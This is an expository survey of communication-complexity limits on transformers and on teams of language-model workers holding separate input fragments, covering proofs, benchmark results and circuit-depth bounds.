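Suppose one of these algorithms runs on an input of length 2N, with Alice holding the first half and Bob the second. Alice only needs to send Bob C·log N bits for him to compute everything the transformer does in his half, where C depends on the algorithm but not on N. This is enough because her positions fall into a fixed number of groups, and the heads in his half treat all positions in a group alike. She only has to send a total for each group, and each total over N positions takes about log N bits.

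Equality needs N bits, so no algorithm of this kind can check whether the two halves are the same. Huang and colleagues similarly show that none can copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of arbitrary length. By the residual count, such an algorithm also cannot look up an arbitrary entry of a growing table in the first half, which is only one step of pointer chasing. The bound holds for any number of layers, unlike the earlier single-layer results, but it depends on the restriction on how heads use positions.

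The experiments trained ordinary transformers on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. Success was predicted for tasks where a program was found in C-RASP, a small language that can count earlier positions with some property and compare the counts. The predictions matched the results on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages. For example, models that learned to copy strings without repeated symbols could also copy longer ones, but with repeated symbols they failed on longer strings. The models were small and the inputs short, and the theory does not establish how long the training inputs must be to guarantee success.

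C-RASP cannot express parity, and transformers have long had trouble with it on longer inputs. If Alice and Bob each held half of the input, Alice would need to send Bob only one bit, the parity of her half, so communication between the halves doesn't explain why parity is hard for transformers.

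## Language-model teams that each hold one fragment

When a document is too long for one language model, developers often split it among several copies, which each read one part and send a short report to a manager. As in the sections above, each worker holds a private fragment, but these workers have limited computing power and may have trouble working out what to report.

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) proves how much time and communication teams of transformers need for several tasks, and tests protocols that the researchers wrote in advance. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives teams 30 tasks and lets the workers decide what to send and to whom.

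### Steps and messages as a graph

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues divide an input of N tokens equally among w workers and draw the computation as a graph. Each point in the graph is one worker at one moment. The worker can write a token for itself, as in chain of thought, and the graph then has an arrow to the same worker at the next moment. It can also send a token to one other worker or to all of them. Each worker takes in one token at a time, and the manager's last token is the answer. The graph has four measures:

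- Depth is the length of the longest path, which is the number of tokens that must come one after another. It approximates running time. (In earlier sections, depth counted levels of combiners, but here a single level can take many tokens.)
- Width is the number of workers, w.
- Size is the number of points, or the total work of the whole team.
- Communication is the number of times a worker sends a token to others. A broadcast counts once.

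A single worker can simulate the team by playing each member in turn, so splitting a task reduces the total work by at most a constant factor. Since w workers can do at most w steps at once, the depth is at least the size divided by w.

The proofs use a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. The number of layers and heads stays fixed as the input grows. The lower bounds also hold for ordinary attention if the numbers have fixed precision and the vectors have fixed width.

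### Why a faster team needs more messages

Suppose a task needs only five messages, no matter how long the input is or how many workers share it. We can then divide the input among N workers, one token each. Each worker processes only its token and at most a few incoming messages, so it finishes in a fixed number of steps.

One transformer that reads the whole input can do the same job almost as quickly. It processes all positions in parallel, so its layers can do all the one-token computations at once and mark the positions where a worker would have sent a message. It then writes the five messages in order and works out how the affected workers would respond. This takes a constant number of written steps, so a team can save at most a constant number of steps.

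Therefore, if the number of messages stays constant as the team grows, the team can reduce the depth by at most a constant factor. Such a team may still be useful because it can read an input that doesn't fit into one worker's context.

### Recall, state tracking and chains of facts

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues find that tasks fall into three regimes. In the first, the team needs hardly any communication and gains no speed. In the second, it gains speed but needs more messages. In the third, it needs many messages and gains no speed. The table shows what the best known protocol requires for a task of each kind, ignoring constant factors.

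| Task | Depth | Messages | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one of N entries | constant | constant | w |
| Track a state through N changes | N/w + log w | w | N |
| Follow k facts, held by at least two workers | k | k | w·k |

In recall, the workers hold pairs of keys and values, and all of them know which key to look for. A transformer can find a key with one attention step. Only the worker that has the key needs to send anything, so the number of messages stays constant as workers are added. If the other workers had to report "not found", as the prompts in the experiments require, the manager would get w messages, one from each worker.

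State tracking covers any process with a fixed number of states, including parity. Amiri and colleagues had proved that a single transformer of this type must write a number of steps proportional to N to compute the parity of N bits. A team of w workers therefore needs at least that much total work, and its depth is at least N/w. The prefix-sum tree comes close to this limit. If 1,000 workers share a million bits, each spends about 1,000 steps on its own fragment, and the tree adds about ten levels. The team must also send at least w messages, since every fragment affects the answer.

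Communication complexity alone would not predict this speedup. It assumes workers with unlimited computing power, who compute the parity of any fragment instantly, so smaller fragments save no time. A team of transformers is faster because each transformer computes parity slowly and saves time when its fragment is smaller.

In a task about chains of facts, the workers hold statements such as "Paula is the boss of Mary", and a question might be "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" The manager broadcasts the next link and the worker that has the fact replies, k times in all. Adding workers does not shorten this process in the worst case. If the relevant facts alternate between two workers, a result about permutations of five items shows that they must exchange a number of bits proportional to k. One token can carry on the order of log(N + k) bits, so the depth must be at least about k/log(N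 + k).

The paper calls k messages optimal, although the division by log(N + k) seems to apply to messages too. The pointer-chasing bound of Fischer and colleagues would remove the logarithm if the number of facts is at least the square of the number of hops.

### Voting on parity

A popular alternative to dividing the input is majority voting, in which each copy of the model reads the whole input and answers alone, and the most common answer wins. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that if each voter may write only about log N tokens, computing parity correctly on every input requires a number of voters that grows faster than any power of N. The prefix-sum tree needs only N workers at the same depth.

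The proof turns the vote into a circuit. A voter that writes about log N tokens can produce roughly N^(C·log N) different sequences of reasoning, for some constant C. For each sequence, a circuit of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of levels can check whether the voter would write it. Another OR gate extracts the answer from the one sequence that passes the check, and a single majority gate combines the votes. Aspnes and colleagues proved in 1991 that such a circuit needs about 2^(N^(1/(4d))) gates to compute parity, where d is the number of levels. Each voter contributes relatively few gates, so computing parity takes a great many voters.

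This is an asymptotic result. Apart from constant factors, the logarithm of the number of voters must be at least N^(1/(4d)) − (log N)². For a million bits, N^(1/(4d)) is about 32 even with d = 1, while (log₂ N)² is about 400, so the formula gives no useful minimum. The result also applies only to voting without errors, though Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conjecture a similar bound for good accuracy. A voter that may write N tokens can count the 1s.

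### Tests with Llama models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these protocols mainly with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts told each worker its role, and ordinary code passed the messages along, so the models did not have to work out how to cooperate. For comparison, eight copies of the same model each read the whole input and voted.

The needle test used only the 8B model. The researchers hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco in a collection of essays, which they repeated to make longer texts. The voters became less accurate as the text grew and had some trouble when the sentence was near the beginning or the end. A team that divided the text among workers stayed accurate at all the lengths tested, and its token use hardly changed. With lists of keys and values, the 70B model's voters did about as well as the team on shorter lists, and sometimes better.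 The team did better only on longer ones.

The parity tests used strings of 16 to 512 bits. The prefix-sum tree with the 70B model was more accurate than voting at every length shown, especially on long strings. It also did better than a team in which all workers report to one manager. With eight-bit fragments, that manager must combine 64 reports for the longest strings, while each call in the tree reads only four bits.

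However, the tree makes 85 calls for 256 bits. By the formula for noisy XOR reports, a 1% error rate per call would make the final answer right only 59% of the time, so the method works only if a model is almost perfect on four bits. The 8B model flipped bits more often and was less accurate.

As predicted, teams that sent more messages generally needed less depth. Depth rose slightly at the highest levels of communication because the models repeated the question and explained the procedure before answering, which added tokens to every call.

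The chain questions used 50 names, 20 relations, and 100, 200 or 500 facts, with 4 to 20 hops. Each worker held 20 facts. The team that followed the chain one link at a time was usually more accurate than the voters, and the difference grew with the number of hops and was larger with 500 facts. With four hops, the voters were sometimes more accurate. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that the risk of failing in one of the rounds then outweighs the difficulty of finding facts in a longer list. With 500 facts and four hops, 25 workers give 100 answers in total, and if each answer is right 99.9% of the time, all 100 are right only about 90% of the time.

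These results show that the models can carry out the protocols, but the tests do not isolate the effect of communication, because the team's workers also read much shorter inputs than the voters do. The researchers left out reasoning models because they tend not to follow a prescribed method and their reasoning may be hidden, which would make its length a poor measure of depth.

### Teams that organise themselves

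In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the workers have to find a protocol themselves. Each worker receives its fragment, a description of the task, and a list of possible actions, but no assigned role. The prompts include hints about the structure of the task, such as a suggestion that the workers might choose a leader. The workers can exchange messages for up to 100 rounds, and a message sent in one round arrives in the next.

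There are ten tasks at each of three levels:

- At level I, one worker can collect a short report from each of the others. Examples are finding the maximum, counting votes and computing a checksum by XOR.
- At level II, most tasks depend on neighbouring fragments, as with running totals or a pattern that crosses from one fragment into the next.
- At level III, any fragment may affect any part of the answer. Examples are sorting a list and multiplying matrices.

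Liu and colleagues ran every task with teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 workers. Depending on the configuration, workers could send messages to named recipients, broadcast to everyone, or read and write shared files. With three open-weight models, this makes 54 configurations, and running each task once in each configuration gives 1,620 runs. The total input grows with the team, so each fragment stays about the same size.

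DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average success rate of 37%, GPT-OSS-120B 17% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8%. The success rate is the share of workers that submit the right answer. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it averaged 62% at level I, 35% at level II and 12% at level III. It fell sharply in larger teams:

| Workers | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level I | 85% | 72% | 69% | 66% | 38% | 41% |
| Level II | 62% | 55% | 28% | 30% | 17% | 14% |
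| Level III | 36% | 17% | 10% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The workers often found a sensible pattern of communication. When 20 of them looked for a maximum, almost all messages went to worker 0. For running totals, they wrote mainly to their neighbours, and for sorting they wrote to nearly everyone. When DeepSeek used directed messages, setting aside one round for planning raised its success from 40% to 47% at level II and from 12% to 18% at level III, but made little difference at level I.

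### A single worker with the whole input

Liu and colleagues also gave the entire input to one worker to find out how hard the tasks are without communication. The table shows their results for GPT-OSS-120B. Each column gives the team size its inputs were made for, so the single worker in the last column reads as much as 100 workers together.

| Input made for | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
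| Level I, single worker | 97% | 93% | 77% | 63% | 33% | 20% |
| Level I, team | 82% | 65% | 51% | 48% | 18% | 10% |
| Level III, single worker | 80% | 73% | 60% | 43% | 27% | 10% |
| Level III, team | 41% | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the teams do worse than the single worker because of coordination, not the difficulty of the tasks. The teams do worse in every column, so splitting the input clearly hurts performance. But most of the decline as inputs grow also occurs without any communication. At level I, performance falls by 77 percentage points for the single worker between the smallest and the largest input, and by 72 for the team. Larger teams therefore fail more often partly because their inputs are longer.

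The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the team figures in this comparison do not match the main results for the same model. For two workers, the comparison's figures average 62% over the three levels, while the main results give 34%.

### What the number of messages can explain

Levels I and II need the same order of communication, since a collector at level I needs w − 1 reports and a chain of neighbours at level II needs w − 1 exchanges. The difference between 62% and 35% therefore cannot come from the number of messages alone. The chain does take longer, because with 100 workers a message needs 99 of the 100 rounds to pass from one end to the other. A tree would take far fewer rounds, but the workers would have to devise it.

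Every worker must also submit the answer, whereas in Yao's model only one party needs to know it. For a maximum, this adds only w − 1 messages, in which the collector announces the result. For sorting, each worker needs the complete list, so communication at level III can grow like w². The requirement also makes unanimity hard to reach, since 100 workers who each had an independent 99% chance of submitting the right answer would all be right in only 37% of runs.

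The limits on communication did not rule out success on typical tasks. An average fragment took up 312 tokens, so 100 fragments come to about 31,000, and each model could read 128,000. If every worker broadcast its fragment once, each would have the whole input and face the same problem as the single worker, though some fragments were too large for this.

The XOR checksum shows most clearly that communication was not the obstacle, because each worker has to report only one small number, as it does for a maximum. With DeepSeek-V3.1, 93% of workers found the maximum and 100% got the vote right, but only 6% got the checksum right. As with parity, a wrong report is far more likely to change an XOR than a vote. The models may also be bad at computing XOR.

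In one run of the checksum task, 100 workers submitted 12 different answers. Of these workers, 86 submitted 146, and the rest submitted numbers from 42 to 238. In a reported failure on the same task, also with 100 workers, one worker submitted 208 after hearing from only 28 of them, when the right answer was 114. If both examples used the same data, the 86 who agreed were also wrong.

### Workers that have the data and still get it wrong

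Liu and colleagues used rules to identify three kinds of failure in the logs, and two annotators reviewed a sample. In 112 runs, a worker submitted an answer before it had received messages from enough other workers. In 90 runs, the workers submitted different answers. In 86 runs, a worker had received all the data it needed but still made a mistake, such as submitting 619 instead of 620.

A run can belong to more than one of these groups. The percentages in the paper imply that it classified about 301 runs, with 153 successes and 148 failures. So in more than half of the failures, at least one worker had all the data and got the answer wrong. The classified runs had a higher success rate than the experiment as a whole, so this share may not apply to all 1,620 runs.

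Communication lower bounds imply that a worker that has heard from 28 of 100 others cannot know the XOR of all the fragments, so it should have waited before answering. The bounds do not force an early answer, since the missing messages could still have arrived. They also cannot explain a wrong answer from a worker that has received the whole input.

Liu and colleagues also use partial scores to argue that workers gather information but fail to integrate it. At level I, DeepSeek's partial score was 88%, but its success rate was 62%. This is weaker evidence than the logs, because answers close to the right one also earn partial credit. For example, a worker could get close to an average without hearing from everyone.

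They interpret the fall in messages per pair of workers similarly. DeepSeek's workers sent about 2.8 messages to each possible recipient in teams of two, but only 0.14 in teams of 100. That is still about 14 messages per worker, many more than a collector needs at level I. It could well be too few for sorting, which may require every pair to exchange data.

### Later tests that separate the causes

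Liu and colleagues tested three models from 2025 and left out closed models because of the cost, so the success rates may not apply to the strongest models now available. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) uses somewhat newer but small models, mainly Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. Chu and Shen designed their tasks to distinguish between messages that lack the necessary information, workers that choose the wrong information to send, and readers that misuse what they receive.

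In one example, one worker sees which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another sees which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each worker can only report a 50% probability that they match, whatever it has seen. These reports are accurate but don't help answer the question, which a single bit naming the connector would settle. The experiment added requirements such as capacity and temperature. The team got 44 of 60 cases right when the workers exchanged probabilities, and all 60 when a fixed rule forwarded the underlying specifications instead.

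In another task, one worker holds a table of yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry they need. As in pointer chasing, the table holder can send far less if it hears the question first. With tables of 16 or 64 entries and a limit of 64 tokens, Chu and Shen got 100 right answers out of 100 when the table holder heard the question first, and 74 when it had to send numbered entries without knowing the question.

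This advantage disappeared when the researchers used a more compact code, because the whole table then fitted within the limit. With 1,024 entries, the compact table fitted into 256 tokens, but Qwen3.5-27B still read the wrong answer from it in three of 25 cases. When the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it got all 25 right. The message had been sufficient, but the model needed more computation to use it. A smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, failed to send the question to the table holder in 32 of 50 exchanges.

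*PerspectiveGap* (2026) cites HiddenBench, a benchmark on which groups of models with divided information did much worse than a single model that had all of it. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) notes that a model may fail to use another's observations even when it receives them in full. In *Collective Emergent Alignment* (2026), messages from peers supplied missing information but sometimes weakened reasoning that a model had already done.

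### Short messages can also help

In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that short messages lose information but can also remove material that would distract the next worker, so a team could sometimes do better than one worker with the full record. They study chains in which each worker does one part of a task and passes a summary to the next. The summary limits what later workers know about earlier steps, although the input is not split into private fragments as in the cases above.

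With no limit on the summary's length, a team could reproduce whatever a single worker does by passing on the whole record. Yu and colleagues define the gain from a short summary as the amount of earlier material it removes, minus β times the relevant information it loses. They treat β as larger for stronger models, which can make better use of a long record. They do not measure β directly, and they judge from the structure of each benchmark how much a good summary must contain, so the formula is more useful for explaining the results than for predicting their size.

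They compared each chain with a single worker that followed the same plan but kept the full record. The models, from weakest to strongest, were Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-27B. ALFWorld is a set of simulated household tasks in which a summary needs to include little more than an object's location. Short summaries raised success there by 19, 16 and 2 percentage points, respectively. On TravelPlanner's hard constraints, which apply to the whole itinerary, they raised success by 2 and 16 points for the two weaker models but lowered it by 23 points for the strongest.

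Yu and colleagues also tested a single worker with no imposed plan. On ALFWorld, the weakest model succeeded 37% of the time alone and 55% as a chain of workers. The strongest model succeeded 90.3% of the time alone and 89.5% as a chain, so dividing the work did not help it.

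## When any worker may read any part of the input

The bounds for equality, disjointness and inner product depend on how the input is divided. For example, if worker i holds the pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), it can report whether both are 1, and a parity tree can compute the inner product from the n one-bit reports. For 10,000 terms, only one bit then has to pass between the two halves of the tree, down from 9,989.

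For inner product, these bounds describe a bad split of the input, and a designer who controls the decomposition can avoid them by choosing another split or letting every worker look up whatever it needs. But some functions have no good split, and even workers who can look up anything face limits on the number of levels and calls.

### Functions with no good split

To show that a function has no good split, we need Hromkovic's minimum over all balanced splits, which give each party half of the input bits. Without the balance requirement, one party could hold the whole input. Hromkovic uses this minimum because someone who cuts a parallel computer in two usually knows roughly how many input bits enter each half, but not which ones.

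One of his examples shows that a single split may not work for several questions. The input is two texts of m bits each, and the question is whether the second equals the first shifted by j places, wrapping round at the end. For any one j, a split that keeps the compared bits together needs only one bit of communication. But suppose the designer must choose the split before learning j. In a balanced split, one party, say Alice, holds at least half of the first text, so Bob holds at least half of the second. This separates at least m²/4 pairs of bits, one from each text. Each pair is compared under exactly one of the m shifts, so some shift compares at least m/4 separated pairs. For that shift, Alice and Bob must test equality on m/4 bits, which takes m/4 bits of communication.

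If j is part of the input, this becomes a single function that requires at least roughly m/4 bits of communication under every balanced split. Hromkovic also constructs two yes-or-no questions about a 4n-bit input, each of which requires at most one bit of communication under its best split. Deciding whether at least one of the answers is yes, however, requires at least 2n/3 − 6 bits under every balanced split.

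A more natural example asks whether a group contains a triangle, meaning three people who all know each other. Each input bit records whether one pair know each other. However the designer divides the pairs between Alice and Bob, Hromkovic finds many possible triangles with one side in Alice's half and another in Bob's. He fixes the third side of each as present and rules out all other triangles. Alice and Bob must then decide whether any of these triangles has both of its remaining sides, which is disjointness. This gives a lower bound of n/(8·10^10) bits for n pairs, which exceeds one bit only for groups of more than 400,000 people. Hromkovic describes the bound as only of theoretical importance.

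In *Negations are powerful even in small depth*, Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues (2025) use a network of n vertices in which every balanced split of the vertices cuts a large share of the links. The input selects some of the vertices, and the question is whether exactly one link joins two selected vertices. For any split, a random set of well-separated links will almost certainly include many that cross it. If only the ends of those links can be selected, Alice and Bob again face a form of disjointness. Cavalar and colleagues prove that covering all the "no" inputs takes at least 2^(cn) balanced rectangles for some constant c, even if each rectangle uses its own split. Alice and Bob therefore need a number of bits proportional to n under every balanced split. Preparing M splits and picking the most convenient one for each input hardly helps, since it lowers the minimum by at most log₂ M bits.

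The result also limits trees of workers with private fragments. In a tree with fan-in two where no single worker holds most of the input, some subtree holds between one third and two thirds of it. You can find this subtree by starting at the root and repeatedly moving to the child whose subtree holds more of the input, until you reach a subtree that holds at most two thirds. A number of bits proportional to n must pass over the link above this subtree, however the designer assigned the fragments.

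Most functions are this hard. Suppose the input has 2n bits, and a protocol for some balanced split uses fewer than n bits, including the answer. At each of its fewer than 2^(n−1) decision points, the protocol specifies who speaks and what they send for each of the 2^n strings they might hold. We can therefore write down the whole protocol in about 2^(2n−1) bits, plus at most 2n bits to name the split. A table of the function's values has 2^(2n) bits, about twice as many, so very few functions have such a short description. For 20-bit inputs, fewer than one function in 2^500,000 has one. Hromkovic proves that almost all functions require n bits, the maximum, under every balanced split. The counting argument doesn't identify any particular hard function, and the questions people ask are not random functions.

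### Workers whose fragments overlap

Designers can also let fragments overlap. Shen's *Decomposition Complexity* studies an input in three parts, x, y and z. One worker reads x and y, another reads y and z, and a combiner who reads none of the input computes the answer from their messages, so T(x, y, z) = t(a(x, y), b(y, z)). The decomposition complexity of T is the smallest possible total length of the two messages. If T is the parity of all the bits, each worker sends one bit. By a counting argument like the one above, if x and z are not extremely short, some yes-or-no functions require messages totaling nearly as many bits as the whole input, so the overlap barely reduces the communication they need.

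Shen's explicit example is a table lookup, where y is a 2^k-by-2^k table of bits, x names a row and z names a column. If the two messages have u and v bits, then for a fixed table the first worker's behaviour is a list of 2^k messages, one for each row, and the second worker's is a list of 2^k messages, one for each column. The two lists determine the whole table, because the combiner can find any entry from one message from each list. There are 2^(2^(2k)) tables and at most 2^((u+v)·2^k) pairs of lists, so u + v must be at least 2^k. For a table of about a million bits (k = 10), the workers must send at least 1,024 bits in total, although both have read the entire table. 1,034 bits are enough if the first worker sends the whole row and the second sends the column number. The bound still holds, up to a constant factor, if the answer may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs below one half.

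It's easy to overestimate such costs. Suppose y is a list of 2^k bits, and the workers need the entry whose number is x XOR z, taken bit by bit. Neither worker can rule out any entry, so one might expect that one of them has to send nearly the whole list. Shen describes a method that needs only on the order of n^0.92 bits, where n is the length of the input. For k = 20, it works like this:

1. Both workers write the list as a polynomial in the 20 bits of the entry number, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. It has up to 2^20 terms.
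2. One worker sends the coefficients of all terms with 14 or more variables. There are 60,460 of these.
3. In the other terms, both workers replace each variable by the sum of a bit of x and a bit of z, and multiply out. No resulting term has more than 13 variables, so each has at most six from x or at most six from z.
4. The first worker knows x, so it takes the terms with at most six variables from z and fills in the bits of x. This leaves a polynomial in z with at most 60,460 coefficients, which it sends. The second worker does the same for the remaining terms, with x and z exchanged.

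The workers also send x and z themselves, so the total is about 181,000 bits for a list of more than a million.

In the number-on-forehead model, which Chandra, Furst and Lipton introduced in 1983, each of w workers sees every fragment except one, as if that fragment were written on the worker's own forehead. This is the largest overlap possible without any worker seeing the whole input. Three workers can test whether three texts are identical with two bits and no errors, because one worker can compare the first two texts and another can compare the last two. Inner product, which generalises to w fragments as the parity of the number of positions where all of them have a 1, remains harder. Babai, Nisan and Szegedy proved that it takes on the order of n/4^w bits, where n is the number of positions, and Grolmusz found a protocol that uses on the order of w·n/2^w. The lower bound soon becomes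 trivial as workers are added, since 4^w exceeds n at seven workers when n is 10,000.

### Trees that can look up any bit

If every worker can look up every bit, no cut divides the input, so the bounds on message length no longer apply. Communication complexity can still limit the depth of the tree. Suppose each worker at the bottom looks up one input bit and reports either that bit or its opposite, and each combiner reads two one-bit reports and passes on their AND or OR.

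In 1990, Karchmer and Wigderson found that the minimum depth of such a tree for a function f equals the communication complexity of a two-player game. Alice gets an input x with f(x) = 0, and Bob gets an input y with f(y) = 1. They must agree on a position where x and y differ, and any such position will do. Alice and Bob each hold a complete input, and they are not workers in the tree.

A tree gives a protocol in which Alice and Bob walk down from the root, visiting only nodes whose value is 0 on x and 1 on y. At an AND, at least one child is 0 on x, and Alice sends one bit to say which. Both children are 1 on y, so the condition still holds. At an OR, Bob names a child that is 1 on y, and both children are 0 on x. The worker they reach at the bottom reports different values for x and y, so x and y differ at the bit it reads. The protocol uses one bit per level.

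For example, (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂) is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ. If Alice has 11 and Bob has 01, Bob first names the right-hand branch, which is 1 on his input. Alice then names "NOT x₁", which is 0 on hers. This identifies the first position, where their inputs differ.

We can turn a protocol into a tree by putting an AND wherever Alice would speak and an OR wherever Bob would. At each point of the conversation, the inputs still possible form a rectangle A × B, where A is the set of Alice's possible inputs and B is the set of Bob's. The tree below that point should output 0 on everything in A and 1 on everything in B. By the end of a conversation, Alice and Bob have named a position i at which every member of A differs from every member of B. All members of A therefore have the same bit at i, and all members of B have the opposite bit, so a worker that reports either bit i or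 its opposite can output 0 on A and 1 on B.

At a node above the leaves, suppose Alice's next bit divides A into two parts. The left subtree is 0 on one part and the right subtree is 0 on the other, so their AND is 0 on all of A. Both subtrees are 1 on B, so the AND is 1 there. If Bob sends the next bit, it divides B instead, and the same reasoning works with OR in place of AND and the roles of 0 and 1 swapped. At the root, A contains every input with f = 0 and B every input with f = 1, so the tree computes f, with one level per bit.

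The theorem also covers wider combiners. As Korten (2026), in *Top-Down Lower Bounds for All Depths*, states it, a tree of depth d whose combiners each read up to 2^m reports corresponds to a protocol with d messages of m bits. (*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adapts the walk down the tree to two debaters and a judge.)

### Parity takes 2 log n levels

In the game for parity, Alice has a string with an even number of 1s and Bob has one with an odd number. Alice sends the parity of the left half of her string, and Bob tells her whether the parity of his left half is different. If it is, they continue with the left halves. Otherwise the right halves must have different parities, and they continue with those. Each halving takes two bits, so they find a differing position with 2·log₂ n bits when n is a power of two.

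No protocol can do better. This follows from a bound that Khrapchenko proved around 1971, which we can derive from rectangles. We call an even string and an odd string neighbours if they differ in exactly one position. Each of the 2^(n−1) even strings has n neighbours, so there are n·2^(n−1) neighbouring pairs. The inputs that lead to one transcript form a rectangle, with p strings for Alice and q for Bob, and Alice and Bob name the same position i for all of these inputs. Neighbours in the rectangle therefore differ only at i, so each string has at most one neighbour there, and the rectangle contains at most min(p, q) ≤ √(pq) neighbouring pairs. If there are L rectangles, their areas add up to 4^(n−1), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the square roots of their areas add up to at most √L·2^(n−1). Together the rectangles contain all n·2^(n−1) neighbouring pairs, so √L is at least n, and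 L is at least n².

Each rectangle corresponds to one worker at the bottom of the tree. A tree for parity therefore needs at least n² lookups and at least 2·log₂ n levels. *Shrinkage of De Morgan Formulae by Spectral Techniques* describes the n² bound as tight. For 2^20 bits, about a million, a tree needs at least 40 levels and more than a trillion lookups. The circuit described in the section on parity also had about 40 levels but only a few million gates, because a circuit can send one result to several combiners, while a tree has to compute it again for each one. With combiners that can compute XOR, 20 levels and one lookup per bit are enough.

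### How little we can prove about depth

*Communication Complexity Towards Lower Bounds on Circuit Depth* (Edmonds, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2000) describes a protocol that finds a differing position for any function. Alice and Bob hold different strings of k bits. They take turns, with Alice sending her first bit, Bob his second, Alice her third, and so on. A party who receives a bit that does not match their own string sends a 1 on their next turn and 0s from then on. At the end, each sends one more bit to say whether they found a mismatch. The last 1 from a party who found one marks the place, and if neither found one, the strings differ in the last bit. They send k + 2 bits in total, so every function of k bits has a tree with at most k + 2 levels.

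Most functions need almost that many levels, at least about k − O(log k). This follows from a counting argument in the style of Riordan and Shannon, since there are too few shallow trees to compute most functions.

The best proven lower bound for an explicit function is (3 − o(1))·log₂ n levels, where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. Håstad proved it in 1998, and *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* (2024) notes that only its lower-order terms have been improved in the more than 25 years since. Much stronger bounds exist for trees that can't negate input bits. *Communication Lower Bounds via Query Complexity* (Göös, 2016) gives an explicit function for which such trees need on the order of n/log n levels.

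| For 2^20 input bits | Levels |
|---|---|
| Parity | exactly 40 |
| Best proved minimum for an explicit function | below 60 |
| Explicit function without negation (Göös) | order of 52,000 |
| Most functions | close to 1,048,576 |
| Enough for any function (Edmonds and colleagues) | 1,048,578 |

Karchmer, Raz and Wigderson proposed a way to close this gap. Suppose we apply a function g to each of several blocks of input and then apply f to the results. The obvious tree has the depth of f plus the depth of g. In the game, Alice and Bob first find a block on which g gives them different results, and then find a differing bit in that block. The composition conjecture states that no tree is much shallower than the obvious one. Filmus, Meir and Tal (2021) state the conjecture in terms of lookups, as the claim that the size of the smallest tree for the composition is roughly the product of the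 sizes for f and g.

If the conjecture is true, some efficiently solvable problems need more than any constant multiple of log n levels. Functions of log₂ n bits are small enough to list in full as part of the input, and most of them need nearly log₂ n levels. Stacking log n/log log n layers of such functions would then require about (log n)²/log log n levels. Edmonds and colleagues proved nearly this kind of bound for a communication problem where a bound is easier to prove, in which Alice and Bob know only that a difference at one point of the stack implies a difference somewhere just below it. Edmonds and colleagues know of no functions whose composition needs less depth than the sum of the depths they need separately.

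The conjecture remains unproved in general. *KRW Composition Theorems via Lifting* (de Rezende, Meir and colleagues, 2021) reports that it has been proved for every outer function f, but only when the inner problem is parity or finding a difference between two arbitrary strings. The paper also proves the version without negation for many inner functions.

Korten hopes his method may eventually help with the conjecture, but says there is no clue yet whether it will. The method gives a new proof of the exponential bound for parity at fixed depth. Hastad's proof worked up from the bottom of the tree, while Korten's starts at the root and follows Alice and Bob's conversation down. It shows that, after each message, some rectangle remains in which the even and odd strings are hard to tell apart on a small random set of positions. Earlier arguments of this kind covered only depths three and four.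 According to Korten, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the first proof for all depths without human help, and he and the model then improved the bound until it nearly matched Hastad's.

### HCH with pointers

In some versions of HCH, a message can contain pointers. A pointer is a short label for a piece of data, and whoever receives it can open it or pass it on unopened. Since a pointer to one of a million items takes only 20 bits, a copy can reach any part of the input even if all messages are short. Recursive language models, discussed below, work similarly.

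A tree of unlimited size can compute any yes-or-no function of its input. Every function of n bits has an AND/OR tree with at most n + 2 levels, and each role in that tree is easy, since a copy only has to look up one bit or combine two. The copies start out identical, so each has to learn its role from its question, and naming one of about 2^n roles takes about n bits. Instead of sending the full name, a parent can send a pointer to its own question plus one bit for "left" or "right". A copy that needs to know its full position can ask further copies to follow the chain of pointers.

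Communication bounds therefore can't show that any such function is impossible for this kind of HCH. They can only show that computing it takes a lot of work, and for explicit functions they show very little. A worker that reads 1,000 bits can replace an AND/OR tree with many levels, so Håstad's lower bound, which is under 60 levels for a million bits, doesn't rule out a single level of such workers. The simple fan-in argument from the section on parity is stronger and shows that at least two levels are needed.

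The known constructions are far too large to run. For an arbitrary function of 100 bits, the tree may need up to 2^102 lookups, or about 5 × 10^30.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Even an easy question can require many calls if each call can read only part of the input. Suppose any two of a contract's 10,000 clauses might conflict, and only a worker that reads both clauses can recognise the conflict. Each call can read 200 clauses. The designer can cut the contract into 100 blocks of 100 clauses and give each call two blocks. There are 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs of blocks, so 4,950 calls compare every clause with every other.

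The messages are tiny, since each call reports one bit and the root only checks whether any call found a conflict. Almost all the work is reading. The calls read 990,000 clauses in total, or each clause 99 times.

A better arrangement uses fewer calls, but not by a large factor. Each clause must be read alongside 9,999 others, at most 199 per call, so at least 51 calls must read it. For all 10,000 clauses, that makes at least 510,000 readings, and at most 200 fit in a call, so at least 2,550 calls are needed. To get closer to that minimum, we can place the clauses on a 59 × 59 grid, with up to three at each point, and have each call read one line of the grid. The lines are the 59 columns and, for each slope a and starting height b from 0 to 58, the set of points whose height in column i is the remainder when a·i + b is divided by 59. Because 59 is prime, any two points lie on exactly one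 line, so every pair of clauses is read together in some call. There are 3,540 lines, each with at most 177 clauses, so 3,540 calls are enough.

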